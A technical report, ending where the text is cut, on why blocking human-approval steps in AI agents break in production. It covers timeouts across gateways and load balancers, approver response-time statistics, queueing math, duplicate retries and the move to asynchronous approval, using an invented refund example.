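# Why blocking human approval fails in production AI agents: latency, timeouts and saved state

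## What a blocking approval is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. Agents look up records, edit files, send messages and move money, and organisations want a person to approve some of these actions first, an arrangement engineers call "human in the loop". In its simplest form, the agent sends a question to a person and waits, with its process (one running copy of a program, with its own share of the computer's memory) still running and its connection open, until the person answers. This is a blocking approval, also known as a synchronous approval. It takes only a few lines of code and works well when the person answers within seconds, but it can fail at several points between the question and the action when the answer takes an hour.

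The rest of this report uses an invented example. A customer writes in an online shop's support chat that a $500 armchair arrived with a broken leg. The shop's AI support agent reads the order and proposes a full refund. Shop policy requires a team lead to approve a refund that large, and the team lead is at lunch.

### The agent loop

A language model cannot issue a refund by itself, because it only produces output for other software to read. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes how the model and the developer's code divide the work. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. When a tool fits the task, the model's response contains a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, such as "refund, order 1182, 500 dollars". No money moves until the developer's code reads the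 request and contacts the payment service. The code then sends the outcome back to the model, which produces another request or a final answer. Each response includes a label giving the reason it stopped, and as long as that reason is tool use, the code runs the requested tool and returns the result to the model.

The refund takes three turns of this loop. The model requests the order record, then requests the refund, and then writes a message to the customer. All three turns belong to one run, which is one execution of an agent on one task, including any pauses. Reading the order changes nothing outside the agent. The refund and the message are effects, meaning changes that an action makes outside the agent. Approval matters for effects because the shop can discard a bad proposal without loss but may have trouble recovering money it has paid out.

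In the loop that Anthropic describes, each new request to the model contains the original messages, the model's earlier response and the result of the tool. The model does not retain the conversation between requests, so the developer's program has to. *12 Factor Agents* (Dex, 2025) shows the whole loop in about ten lines of code, built around a list to which the program appends every proposed step and every result. If the program stops and nobody has saved that list, it cannot be recovered from the model.

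### Where the approval gate sits

A tool call is only a request, so software can intervene after the model chooses an action and before any code performs it. An approval gate at this point prevents the action from going ahead without a recorded human decision. Dex, who writes for HumanLayer, a vendor of software in this area, says the ability to interrupt an agent here is his first request to every maker of agent frameworks. He considers the alternatives poor. Without this ability, a developer can hold the task in memory during the wait and start over if the process dies, restrict the agent to harmless work such as research, or give it the dangerous tools and hope it uses them safely.

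OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* shows a gate in a customer support agent much like the one in the refund example. The developer marks the tool that cancels orders as needing approval. The model can still propose to cancel order 123, but the software records a pending approval instead of running the tool, and the application then approves or rejects the call. The rule can also be a function that inspects the tool's arguments, so the shop could let the agent refund 20 dollars without approval but require approval for 500. The agent would not need approval to read the order.

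The gate has to be in code because a model can skip an instruction to ask for approval, although the two approaches look alike in a demonstration. Dex gives an example of each. In one, the model's instructions tell it to use a "request approval" tool before sensitive software deployments, but nothing stops it from requesting the deployment directly. In the other, ordinary code asks a person every time the model proposes a deployment to production. However, a gate in code covers only the actions that pass through it. If the support agent can also run commands on a server that holds the payment credentials, it could still move money without using the gated refund tool. OpenAI advises developers to put checks next to the tool that creates the side effect, since its agent-level checks do not run at every step of a workflow.

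An approval gate in the developer's code comes too late for tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, because these have normally finished before the response reaches that code. Refunds, cancellations and deployments usually go through the developer's own code, so a gate there can stop them before they run.

A refusal goes back to the model as the result of the tool call, and the run continues. In the deployment agent that Dex describes, a person rejects a frontend deployment and asks for the backend to go first. The model then proposes the backend deployment, and the code asks for approval again. Approvers can also amend a request. Anthropic lets an application change a tool's inputs before the tool runs, so the team lead could answer "yes, but 300 dollars".

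### A blocking approval in code

The following pseudocode adds a gate to the loop in the most direct way.

```
history = [customer's message]

repeat:
    step = ask_model(history)

    if step is a final answer:
        send it to the customer
        stop

    if step needs approval:
        send_message(team_lead, step)
        answer = wait_for_reply()      # the program stands still here
        if answer is "yes":
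            result = run_tool(step)
        else:
            result = "refused: " + answer
    else:
        result = run_tool(step)

    add step and result to history
```

Many developers will write something like this first, which is reasonable. It reads in the order things happen, and the tool cannot run until the reply arrives. Existing frameworks support the pattern directly. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* includes an example in which the developer supplies a function that asks a person over Slack, and the agent waits for that function to return. In Anthropic's agent toolkit, the equivalent function can stay pending indefinitely, but the servers and networks around the toolkit have their own limits.

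For the line `wait_for_reply()` to end as intended, several things must survive the whole wait together:

- The process must keep running, and so must the machine underneath it.
- Its memory must stay intact, because the history, the proposed refund and the program's place in its own instructions exist nowhere else.
- The connection that will bring the reply must stay open. So must the connection to the customer's chat window, where the final message goes, and any other that the program opened earlier and expects to use again, such as one to a database.
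- The credentials must remain valid. The program obtained its access token for the payment service before the question went out and will use it only after the yes.

Sometimes a second program does the waiting. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) describes agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Its example is a script that deletes data from a production database. In many earlier systems, the server that offered the tool sent the confirmation question over an open connection and kept the unfinished call in its own memory, so the answer had to reach that same server. This is easy on a laptop, where there is only one server, but a company typically runs several identical copies behind a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among them. The company must then make sure that the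 answer reaches the right copy and that this copy still exists.

Microsoft warns in the documentation for AutoGen, its framework for teams of agents, that a call to the component that stands in for the user holds up the whole team and leaves it in a state that a developer can't save or resume. The company recommends this method only for short interactions, such as clicking an approval button.

### Blocking the action and blocking the process

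An approval can block the action, which means the action doesn't happen unless someone approves it, or block the process, which means the program stops and waits until they do. The shop needs to block the action to protect its money. Blocking the process is one way to do that, and the two look the same in the pseudocode above because a single line does both.

Pausing a program is separate from preventing an unapproved action. If a programmer, worried about programs that wait forever, makes `wait_for_reply()` return "yes" after five minutes of silence, the process blocks for five minutes and then the shop pays out 500 dollars that nobody approved. Alternatively, the program can write the proposed refund to a database, notify the team lead and exit. No program is waiting, but the refund still can't happen without approval, because the only code that pays refunds first checks for a recorded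 yes. When the team lead answers, a new process reads the answer and continues the task.

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's agent software, states that a tool call that needs approval does not execute if no decision is stored yet. Because the missing record is enough to block the call, no program has to wait for the decision, holding memory, a connection and a valid token.

The alternative to waiting depends on a checkpoint, a saved copy of chosen parts of a run's state from which the run can continue. In the refund example, the checkpoint would hold at least the history and the proposed step. A run is parked when the program has saved its state and its process has ended, or is free for other work, while the run awaits a decision. LangChain's LangGraph framework works this way. The developer chooses an identifier for each saved state, and whoever resumes the run supplies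 the same identifier so that the software loads the right state. A parked run can wait a very long time if its state is in durable storage. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* uses an expense claim as its example and allows for waits of months without a running agent.

Vendors differ on whether the work after the pause is a new run. OpenAI, like the definition above, treats it as the same run, even when the application has stored the state and resumed later. Microsoft describes feedback as going to the "next run".

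Vendors use the word "pause" for both blocking and non-blocking approvals. The waiting function in Anthropic's toolkit pauses execution while the process stays alive. The toolkit also has a "defer" option for answers that may take longer than the process can reasonably run, which lets the process exit and resume later from a saved session. OpenAI's software also pauses the run, but it gives the application a list of pending approvals and a state that the application can store. Someone judging an approval step can therefore learn little from the word and should ask whether the team lead's yes would still take effect if the process died while the question was open. If it would not, the approval is blocking.

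Blocking approval is still reasonable in some settings. A parked run needs a place to store its state, a way to match an answer with the right run, and code to resume the run. A developer at a terminal who confirms each command as it appears gains little from these additions.

### Ten seconds, and an hour

Suppose first that the team lead has her phone on the lunch table. When the model's response arrives with the refund request, the code finds that the amount requires approval, sends her a message with the order number and the sum, and waits. She taps "yes", and her reply comes back over the open connection ten seconds after the message went out. `wait_for_reply()` returns, and the next line sends the refund to the payment service with a token that is still valid. The service confirms the payment, the code adds the confirmation to the history, and the model writes two sentences to the customer,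 whose chat window is still open. The run ends, and the customer has hardly noticed the approval step.

If she has left the phone in the office, the same code faces a wait of an hour or more, and trouble can arise at each of these stages:

1. The question joins others that came in over lunch, so the answer may take much longer than the lunch did.
2. A server or network component closes a connection that has carried no data for some time, or ends a process that has run too long.
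3. The waiting program occupies memory and connections that the runs of other customers could use.
4. If the shop restarts the server and has no checkpoint, the history and the proposed refund disappear with the process.
5. A new process that takes up the task from the beginning may repeat effects that the first one had already completed, such as a message to the customer.
6. The team lead's yes may arrive after the program has given up, or arrive twice, or never arrive, and the shop needs one recorded decision in each case.
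7. A colleague may have sent the customer a new armchair in the meantime, which makes the yes a stale approval: its grounds have changed between the request and the action.

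## How long people take to answer, and how requests pile up

Before the shop builds its refund gate, it needs to estimate how long a run will wait there. The wait, from sending the question to receiving the answer, has three parts. First, the team lead has to be available and notice the question. Second, she may have other questions to answer before this one. The third part, the review itself, is the easiest to picture and often the shortest. She opens the order, looks at the photograph of the broken leg and decides.

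The shop's own records are the best source of data. If human support staff already ask team leads to approve large refunds, the ticket system holds the time of each request and answer. A few weeks of these records give the number of requests per hour, the median wait (half of the requests are answered within this time) and the longest waits, including those over a weekend. A shop without such records can start from published figures, though these mostly come from related activities such as answering email and reviewing code.

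### Measured response times

There appears to be no public dataset of how long agents in production wait for approval, so *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (Choi and Joshi, 2026) uses artificially generated waits to test ways of managing a paused agent's data in memory. It takes 30 minutes as a reference value, on the grounds that email replies take tens of minutes and human reviews of agents' code can take hours.

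The email figure comes from *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015), which examined 187 million messages between 1.3 million pairs of Yahoo Mail users. Half of the replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day, and the most common reply time was two minutes. The sample is old and includes only pairs who had each sent the other at least five replies, and the reply times leave out messages that nobody answered. A program's request to a busy employee could easily wait longer or go unanswered.

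Code review is closer to approval, since the reviewer decides whether a proposed change may go ahead. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a proposed change is called a pull request, and coding agents now open many of them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents and who made 11,429 reviews in total over seven months of 2025. The median time from opening to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues suggest that backlogs grew or that reviewers gave routine agent work lower priority, but they can't rule out a change in when the agents submitted it. They also warn that companies' internal projects may differ from the popular GitHub projects in their data.

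Other studies of agents' pull requests give very different figures. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, found that accepted pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent took 17.2 hours to close, against 3.9 hours for accepted ones that people had written. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the median time to merge a change into the project was shorter for agents as a group than for people in every month it covers. The difference may partly reflect how many changes are merged without discussion. In the data behind *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of their creation, while those that drew a review or a comment took a median of 2.2 hours. The slower group is the better guide for an approval gate, because bots carry out some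 merges and a six-minute merge may involve no human decision.

Waits also depend on what the person has to decide. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) gives a median review time of 3.92 hours for agents' pull requests that concern security and 0.11 hours (under seven minutes) for the rest. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which covers agents' attempts to make software run faster, found a median of 1.2 hours for merged changes and 24.3 hours for rejected ones. Within an hour, 49% of the eventual merges had closed, but only 22% of the eventual rejections. Some of these rejections were automatic closures after inactivity, so the gap overstates how long people hesitated. Even so, treating an hour's silence as consent is risky, because the requests still open by then may include most of those that the team lead would refuse.

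Developers at their own screens answer much sooner. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The median gap before a developer's next message was 1.4 minutes. These gaps fall between tasks, so they measure how soon a person returns to the agent, not how soon they approve a request. The Codex logs give indirect evidence on approvals. They show how much of each tool call passed while the tool was not running, which includes any wait for permission. That time had a median of 0.13 seconds and exceeded ten seconds in one call in a hundred. Many of the calls probably needed no approval, but Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals explain some of the longest delays.

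### Why the mean misleads

In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the mean gap was 46.7 minutes, about 33 times the median. Nine out of ten gaps ended within 20.6 minutes, but a few very long ones raised the mean, with one in a hundred lasting longer than 13.9 hours. Email has the same pattern. Kooti and colleagues report a mean reply time of 1,157 minutes (over 19 hours) and a median of 47 minutes.

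Nights, weekends and absences produce much of this long tail. Kooti and colleagues found slower replies to messages that arrived at night or at the weekend. Invented figures for the shop show how such delays affect the mean. Suppose that 95 of 100 refund requests get an answer in two minutes, and the other five arrive at seven on Friday evening and wait 62 hours, until nine on Monday morning. The mean wait is then a little over three hours, although no request waited close to that long. A four-hour timeout would be longer than the mean but would still cut off all five weekend requests.

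Two sets of waits can also have the same mean but quite different distributions. Choi and Joshi tested three artificial distributions, each with a mean of 30 minutes. In the first, which is lognormal, most waits are shorter than the mean and a few are much longer. In the second, which is exponential, the chance of an answer in the next minute stays the same however long the request has waited. The third is a mixture in which half the waits average one minute and the other half average 59. The figures in this table follow from the parameters that Choi and Joshi give.

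| Pattern (mean wait 30 minutes) | Median wait | Answer within 5 minutes | No answer after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 18 minutes | 10% | 12% |
| Exponential | 21 minutes | 15% | 14% |
| Half quick, half slow | 6 minutes | 50% | 18% |

A program that gives up after five minutes would miss 90% of the answers in the first pattern and half of them in the third. The designer therefore has to base the time limit on the slowest measured answers, for example by using the time within which 99% of answers arrive. The third pattern is also a reason to distrust a pilot in which the developers approve their own agent's requests during office hours, because those answers would mostly come from the quick half.

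### Several gates in one run

A run may need more than one decision. The armchair case could call for a refund, then a replacement order, then a voucher. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68% of the deployed agents in its survey carry out at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% carry out fewer than five. Intervention covers more than approval, but an agent built this way will stop several times in a long task.

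Mean waits in sequence add up, so three gates with a mean wait of 30 minutes each delay the run by 90 minutes on average. The risk of a very long delay also grows. If 5% of requests wait overnight, independently of one another, a run with three gates has a 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, chance of waiting overnight at least once. With ten gates, the chance is 40%. In practice the waits are probably related, since a team lead who has just answered one request is likely to be there for the next, and the true figures would then be lower. But each wait also pushes the next request later in the day, which makes it more likely to wait overnight.

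If no question depends on another's answer, the program can send them all at once, and the run waits only for the slowest answer. With two approvers who work separately and whose response times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 minutes each, this cuts the mean total wait from 60 minutes to 45.

### Little's law

The shop also needs to know how many runs will be waiting at the same time. Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, gives the average:

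average number waiting = arrival rate × mean wait

If agents send 200 approval requests an hour and the mean wait is 30 minutes, an average of 200 × 0.5 = 100 runs are waiting at any time. Each hour's requests add 100 hours of waiting in total, which fits into one hour only if 100 runs wait at once, on average.

The law holds for any pattern of waits and any order of answering. It requires that answers keep up with requests over the period measured, and that the request rate and the wait use the same unit of time. It also requires the mean wait, even though the mean has faults as a guide to timeouts. At 200 requests an hour, the median gap in the data of Zhu and colleagues would give about five waiting runs, while the mean gives 156. Rare long waits account for the difference. In the invented example of 100 refunds, the five weekend requests make up 99% of the total waiting time.

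The list can grow much longer than its average of 100. If every approver is at lunch from noon to one, another 200 requests join it. Requests that nobody answers are worse, because they stay on the list until somebody removes them or the program gives each request an expiry time. If 1% of the 200 requests an hour go unanswered, two more runs get stuck every hour, or 48 a day.

The same law gives the request rate that a fixed amount of space can support. In one simulation, Choi and Joshi assume there is enough memory to hold the data of 425 paused requests. If the mean wait is 30 minutes, 850 requests an hour are enough to fill it. The same calculation applies to a pool of worker processes in which each waiting run occupies one worker.

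### The reviewer as a queue

The mean wait in Little's law depends on how much work reaches each reviewer. Suppose a team lead only reviews refunds and needs two minutes for each, so she can finish 30 an hour. If 24 requests an hour arrived at even intervals and every review took exactly two minutes, no request would have to wait for her. But real requests arrive at irregular times. When three arrive within a minute, the second and third have to wait, even if she was idle just before, because she could not review them in advance.

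The simplest model of this situation is the M/M/1 queue. It has one reviewer, who is always on duty and takes requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so many are short and a few are long, and nobody withdraws a request however long the list becomes. If ρ is the share of her time that the reviewer is busy, which equals the arrival rate divided by the rate at which she can work, then:

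mean wait before review starts = ρ / (1 − ρ) × mean review time

At 24 requests an hour, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and the mean wait before she starts a review is 0.8 / 0.2 × 2 = 8 minutes. At 27 an hour, she is busy 90% of the time, and the mean wait is 0.9 / 0.1 × 2 = 18 minutes. The review adds two minutes, so the mean time to an answer is 10 minutes at the lower rate and 20 at the higher.

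| Requests per hour | Reviewer busy | Mean wait before review starts | Mean time to an answer | Answer takes over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | under 0.1% |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes | 20 minutes | 22% |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes | 60 minutes | 61% |
| 30 | 100% | grows without bound | grows without bound | no stable figure |

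Going from 24 to 27 requests an hour adds an eighth to the work but more than doubles the wait. At 30 an hour the reviewer has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell, so the average wait keeps growing for as long as the load lasts. At 33 an hour the backlog grows by about three requests an hour, and an eight-hour shift ends with about 24 unanswered. The waits in the table for loads just under 30 an hour take days of steady load to build up, so a team lead who starts each morning with an empty list would see shorter waits than the table gives for 29.

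At 27 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer who works from the same list at the same speed cuts the mean wait before review from 18 minutes to about half a minute. The shop can also have the agent ask less often, though approvers may resist this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 22.4% refuse to give an agent blanket permission and want it to ask every time.

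Real reviewers break nearly every assumption in the model. The team lead has other duties, takes breaks and goes home, so a request can wait for hours even when no others are ahead of it. Requests also come in clumps, which lengthen the queue. For instance, a faulty batch of armchairs might lead twenty customers to complain in one morning. Variation in review times also makes waits longer. If every review took exactly two minutes, the mean wait at 24 requests an hour would fall from eight minutes to four, while a few half-hour investigations would raise it. People also choose which request to open first, and may leave the awkward ones for later.

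The model also assumes that the reviewer works at the same pace however long the queue is, but there is evidence against this. As email load rose in the Yahoo data, people answered a smaller share of their messages, wrote shorter replies, and may even have replied faster. The reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study approved 30.1% of the time in their earlier reviews and 36.8% in their later ones, while writing fewer comments on the code. Yu and colleagues think the most likely reason is that attention declined as the workload grew, but they did not measure code quality directly, and the agents may have improved. If they are right, a crowded approval queue might stay shorter than the formula predicts because the reviewer checks each request less carefully, and a team that monitors only waiting time would miss this decline in care.

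The formula is therefore better for finding the point at which waits become a problem than for predicting the wait on a given afternoon. To estimate the wait, the shop can calculate how busy its approvers would be in the busiest hour of the week, based on the time they actually have for reviews, and then add the hours when nobody is on duty.

### How much delay deployed agents can tolerate

Many organisations would accept waits of this kind. Between July and October 2025, Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and received 306 valid responses, 86 of them about systems in production or a pilot phase. For 53 of these systems, respondents reported how long the agent may take to respond. Of these, 66% allowed minutes or longer and 17% set no explicit limit. The researchers also interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems. Fifteen could run asynchronously, so nobody had to wait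 at a screen for the result, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. Only five had to respond in real time, including voice agents.

According to the interviews, teams tolerate slow agents because most of the agents do background work that people used to do more slowly, such as preparing insurance approval requests for clinicians. The teams reported that an agent that takes minutes is still ten times faster than a person. The researchers drew their sample disproportionately from their own professional networks, and they present their findings as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

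This tolerance does not make a blocking approval safe. The survey covered how long users and the business can accept waiting for a complete response, not how long a server will let a process run or a network will hold a silent connection open. "Minutes or longer" also includes systems that can wait only five minutes, which is too short when the median review takes several hours or the team lead is away for the weekend. The hosting company can also end the waiting process overnight, even if the customer with the broken armchair is content to hear about the refund the next day.

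## Finding the timeout that fires first

The request for the $500 refund may pass through half a dozen pieces of software before it reaches the team lead, and each layer has its own timeout. The shortest timeout that applies ends the wait, even if every other layer would allow an hour.

Suppose the shop has moved its gated refund tool to a separate service so that several agents can use it. The agent's program now calls the tool over the network, through a proxy, which forwards traffic, and an API gateway, which routes each request to the right program. The call ends at a function that sends the team lead a chat message asking for approval, waits for her reply and, if she approves, sends the refund to the payment service. The result has to return along the same open connection, so every layer on the path must wait as long as the function does.

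### Idle timeouts and duration limits

An idle timeout limits how long a connection can go without carrying data, while a duration limit caps how long a request or process can last, whether or not data is flowing. Some products have both. AWS's *Quotas for configuring and running a REST API in API Gateway* lists a standard limit of 29 seconds on how long the gateway waits for the program behind it, and a limit of 310 seconds for an idle connection.

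A program can avoid an idle timeout by sending heartbeats, small messages that keep data flowing but carry no result. If the refund function sends one every 20 seconds, each one restarts a 60-second idle clock, which can keep the connection open through the lunch hour. A duration limit counts from the start of the request, so heartbeats don't affect it. With a 15-minute limit, the request ends around the 45th heartbeat.

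Heartbeats can also fail to prevent idle timeouts. Many functions return their whole response at once, so they can't send heartbeats while they wait. A proxy that buffers output may hold heartbeats back, leaving the next connection idle. A heartbeat also shows only that the function is still running, not that the team lead has seen the question.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) combines the two kinds of limit. A client (the program that calls a tool) may restart its timeout whenever it receives a progress message, because the message implies that work is happening. The client should still enforce a maximum that progress messages can't extend. No work is happening during the team lead's lunch, so progress messages sent just to keep the call alive would restart the timeout on a false signal, and the call would still hit the maximum.

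### The limits, layer by layer

The table lists the limits in the order a request reaches them, starting from the agent's program. Vendors revise these values and operators often change the defaults, so a team should check the limits in its own configuration before relying on them.

| Layer | Limit | Kind | Default or hard cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool client (Model Context Protocol's TypeScript library) | 60 seconds | Duration, unless progress messages restart it | Default |
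| Web server (Gunicorn, standard workers) | 30 seconds | Duration, in effect | Default |
| Proxy (nginx) | 60 seconds | Idle | Default |
| Load balancer (AWS Application Load Balancer) | 60 seconds | Idle | Default, adjustable to 4,000 seconds |
| Load balancer in front of Azure App Service | 230 to 240 seconds | Idle | Hard cap |
| API gateway (AWS, Regional and private REST APIs) | 29 seconds | Duration | Default |
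| API gateway (AWS, edge-optimized REST APIs) | 29 seconds | Duration | Hard cap |
| API gateway (AWS, HTTP APIs) | 30 seconds | Duration | Hard cap |
| Serverless function (AWS Lambda) | 3 seconds, adjustable to 900 | Duration | Default of 3, hard cap of 900 |
| Chat platform (Slack) | 3 seconds to acknowledge a button press | Duration | Hard cap |
| Managed agent session (Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, as released in 2025) | 15 minutes without activity, 8 hours in total | Idle, then duration | Default of 15 minutes, hard cap of 8 hours |
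| Server replacement (Kubernetes) | 30 seconds to shut down | Duration | Default |

Developers often quote 29, 230 and 900 seconds as fixed limits, but each figure needs some qualification.

The 29-second limit in AWS's API Gateway was fixed until 2024, when AWS's *Amazon API Gateway integration timeout limit increase beyond 29 seconds* announced that customers could raise it for Regional and private REST APIs, partly to accommodate slow language models. Customers who raise it may have to accept a lower request quota. Edge-optimized REST APIs still have the 29-second cap, and HTTP APIs have a fixed maximum of 30 seconds, according to AWS's *Quotas for configuring and running an HTTP API in API Gateway*. Where the limit is adjustable, AWS explains that the developer has to make changes in four places: the account's quota, the individual API method, the deployed stage of the API and the function's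 own timeout. The ordinary procedure allows up to 90 seconds, and anything longer requires a support case.

The 230-second limit comes from the load balancer in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and developers cannot change it. *How to handle 230 seconds timeout in Azure App Service* (Koneru, 2023) describes it as the longest a request can go without sending any data back, and gives about 240 seconds for applications on Linux. It is an idle timeout, but it acts as a limit on total duration when a function sends nothing until it has its answer, and some descriptions present it that way. The Microsoft documentation quoted in *HTTPTrigger Response Timeout* (Sawtelle, 2022) gives 230 seconds as the maximum time that a function called over HTTP can take to respond, whatever timeout the developer has set for the function. Rajeswari (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, gave a developer with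 slow AI model calls a limit of 230 to 240 seconds and described it as covering the whole request and response. A team that intends to use heartbeats there should therefore test them on its own application first.

One invocation of an AWS Lambda function can run for at most 900 seconds. If the function is behind an API gateway, the gateway ends the caller's request after 29 seconds, even though the function can keep waiting for almost 15 minutes more.

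The team lead can take all weekend to press the button, but once she does, the shop's software has three seconds to acknowledge the press to Slack. If the software pays the refund and waits for the model's next response before acknowledging the press, she may see an error and press again.

AgentCore, which hosts whole agents, ends a session after 15 minutes without activity. An agent can prevent this by reporting that it is busy, but the session still ends after eight hours.

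Replacing a server can end a wait at any point, even if all the other time limits are long. When a team deploys a new version, Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of servers, signals the old copies to stop and kills any that are still running after a grace period, which is thirty seconds by default. That is enough time to finish an ordinary web request, but not to wait for an approver who is away from their desk.

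### How many answers arrive in time

The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement. They assume a mean wait of 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds. If the waits are exponential, the share of answers that arrive within *t* seconds is:

share = 1 − e^(−t / 1800)

The last column uses the lognormal pattern from the previous section.

| Limit | Answers in time, exponential | Answers in time, lognormal |
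|---|---|---|
| 29 seconds | 1.6% | 0.01% |
| 90 seconds | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 230 seconds | 12% | 6% |
| 900 seconds | 39% | 42% |

At 200 requests an hour with exponential waits, about three requests would be answered within 29 seconds. Raising the limit to 90 seconds would save about seven more. To catch 99% of the answers, the limit would have to be about 138 minutes, more than nine times Lambda's maximum.

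A team can often tell which limit fired from how long requests ran before failing. People answer at scattered times, but a timeout ends requests at almost exactly the same age, so a cluster of failures at 29 seconds points to API Gateway and one at 230 seconds to Azure's load balancer. The error code also helps. API Gateway returns HTTP status 504 when its limit expires, according to AWS's *How do I increase the API Gateway integration timeout quota?*, while Sawtelle received a 503 on Azure. After the team raises the limit that fired, failures cluster at the next shortest one.

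### What a timeout leaves unknown

When the gateway returns its error after 29 seconds, the agent's program knows only that no answer has come back. The request may never have reached the function. The question may be sitting unread in the team lead's chat. She may even have said yes and the function may have paid the refund, with only the confirmation lost on the way back. The troubleshooting steps in AWS's *How can I troubleshoot API HTTP 504 timeout errors with API Gateway?* separate cases in which the gateway invoked the program behind it from cases in which it did not, because both can produce the same 504. The developer has to compare the logs on both sides:

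| What happened | Agent program's log | Refund function's log | What the team lead sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request never reached the function | 504 or connection error | No entry | Nothing |
| The function is still waiting | 504 after 29 seconds | Question sent, no answer | An ordinary question |
| The agent's program retried | Several 504s, about 30 seconds apart | Several questions for the same order, with different request numbers | Identical questions |
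| She said yes after the program gave up | 504 | Yes received, refund paid | A completed approval |
| The function reached its own limit before she answered | 504 | Question sent, then a timeout | A question whose buttons no longer work |

The fourth case is the most awkward for the customer. The money has left the shop's account and the team lead thinks the matter is settled, but the agent received a 504 and may tell the customer that the refund failed.

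A cancellation message can reduce this uncertainty but can't remove it. When a client and server use the Model Context Protocol over HTTP, the client cancels a call by closing its response stream, and the server must treat any disconnection by the client as a cancellation. If a proxy drops a silent connection and this looks to the server like the client disconnecting, the server will cancel the refund request although nobody decided to cancel it. The server should then stop work and send no response, and the client should ignore any response that still arrives. But the cancellation may come after the function has already paid the refund. The protocol also has no control over the message in the team lead's chat, so the shop's own code has to withdraw the question or mark it as expired so that she doesn't spend time on a decision nobody will use.

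### How a retry asks the same question twice

Many client libraries and job queues retry failed requests automatically, because many network errors are brief. This works well for reading an order record, but when a blocking approval times out because a person is slow to answer, each retry sends them the same question again.

Suppose the agent's program makes up to three attempts and each one reaches the function. The first question appears in the team lead's chat at noon. The gateway times out 29 seconds later, the program tries again, and by 12:01 there are three questions about order 1182. The third attempt fails at about 12:01:30, and the run ends with an error.

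The outcome depends on when she looks at her phone. At 12:10 all three functions are still running, because each can wait for 15 minutes. If she taps "yes" on every message, the shop may pay 1,500 dollars, unless the payment service recognises the repeats. She might do this to clear her list, or because she assumes the messages concern three different armchairs. At one o'clock all three functions have stopped, and her answers have no effect. The retries also distort the shop's figures, because one refund counts as three requests in the queue.

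The function can't detect these repeats by comparing request IDs, because a retry normally gets a new one. In the current version of the Model Context Protocol, a broken response stream loses the unfinished request, and the client must send it again under a new ID, according to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). This version also removed the option to reconnect and receive the missed messages.

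The agent's program should therefore attach an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across all attempts at the same action. The run number and step number together would work. When the refund service receives a request with a key it has already stored, it returns the existing question instead of sending another. The order number and amount alone aren't enough for a key, because a customer could be owed two equal refunds on one order. If the team lead changes the amount to 300 dollars and the agent makes a new proposal, that proposal needs a new key.

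AWS likewise advises developers to make sure an application is idempotent before retrying after a 504, so that a repeated request has the same effect as a single one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves this to the developer. TinyFish quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". Even if duplicate questions are removed, a program can still make duplicate payments when it later resumes its work.

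### Accept the request, deliver the answer later

The repair is to stop using one request for the whole wait. The refund service accepts the proposal, returns an identifier at once and delivers the decision later. In pseudocode, the service offers two short operations:

```
request_approval(key, refund):
    if a question with this key is on record:
        return its identifier
    identifier = save_question(key, refund)
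    send_message(team_lead, identifier)
    return identifier          # well under a second

check_approval(identifier):
    return "pending", "approved" or "refused"
```

Each operation finishes long before any limit in the table, so no connection has to stay open while the team lead is at lunch. A dropped connection doesn't lose the question, because the service has saved it. If two attempts arrive at the same moment, both may find no question on record, so the database has to reject a second entry with the same key.

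The agent's program can learn the decision by calling `check_approval` at intervals, which is known as polling. With an average of 100 runs waiting, as in the earlier example, polling every five seconds produces 20 requests a second. Polling once a minute produces fewer than two a second and adds about 30 seconds to the average wait, which hardly matters when the wait is half an hour. Alternatively, the service can send the decision in a callback to an address that the program supplied with the request. This avoids repeated checking, but the program may be offline when the callback arrives, so the service has to repeat it until the program acknowledges it. An occasional poll is a useful backup to callbacks.

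Cloud developers have used this pattern for other slow work for years. Koneru suggests it for applications that can't send data to keep the connection alive. The consultancy endjin describes the same approach in Azure Data Factory, Microsoft's service for moving data. When its web step receives HTTP status 202, which means the request has been accepted but not finished, it keeps polling until the work is done, so a long job avoids the 230-second limit.

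### What changed in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol's designers made a similar fix in 2026 and published their reasons. In the November 2025 version, a server still requested user input over an open connection, so the answer had to return to the same server instance that sent the request.

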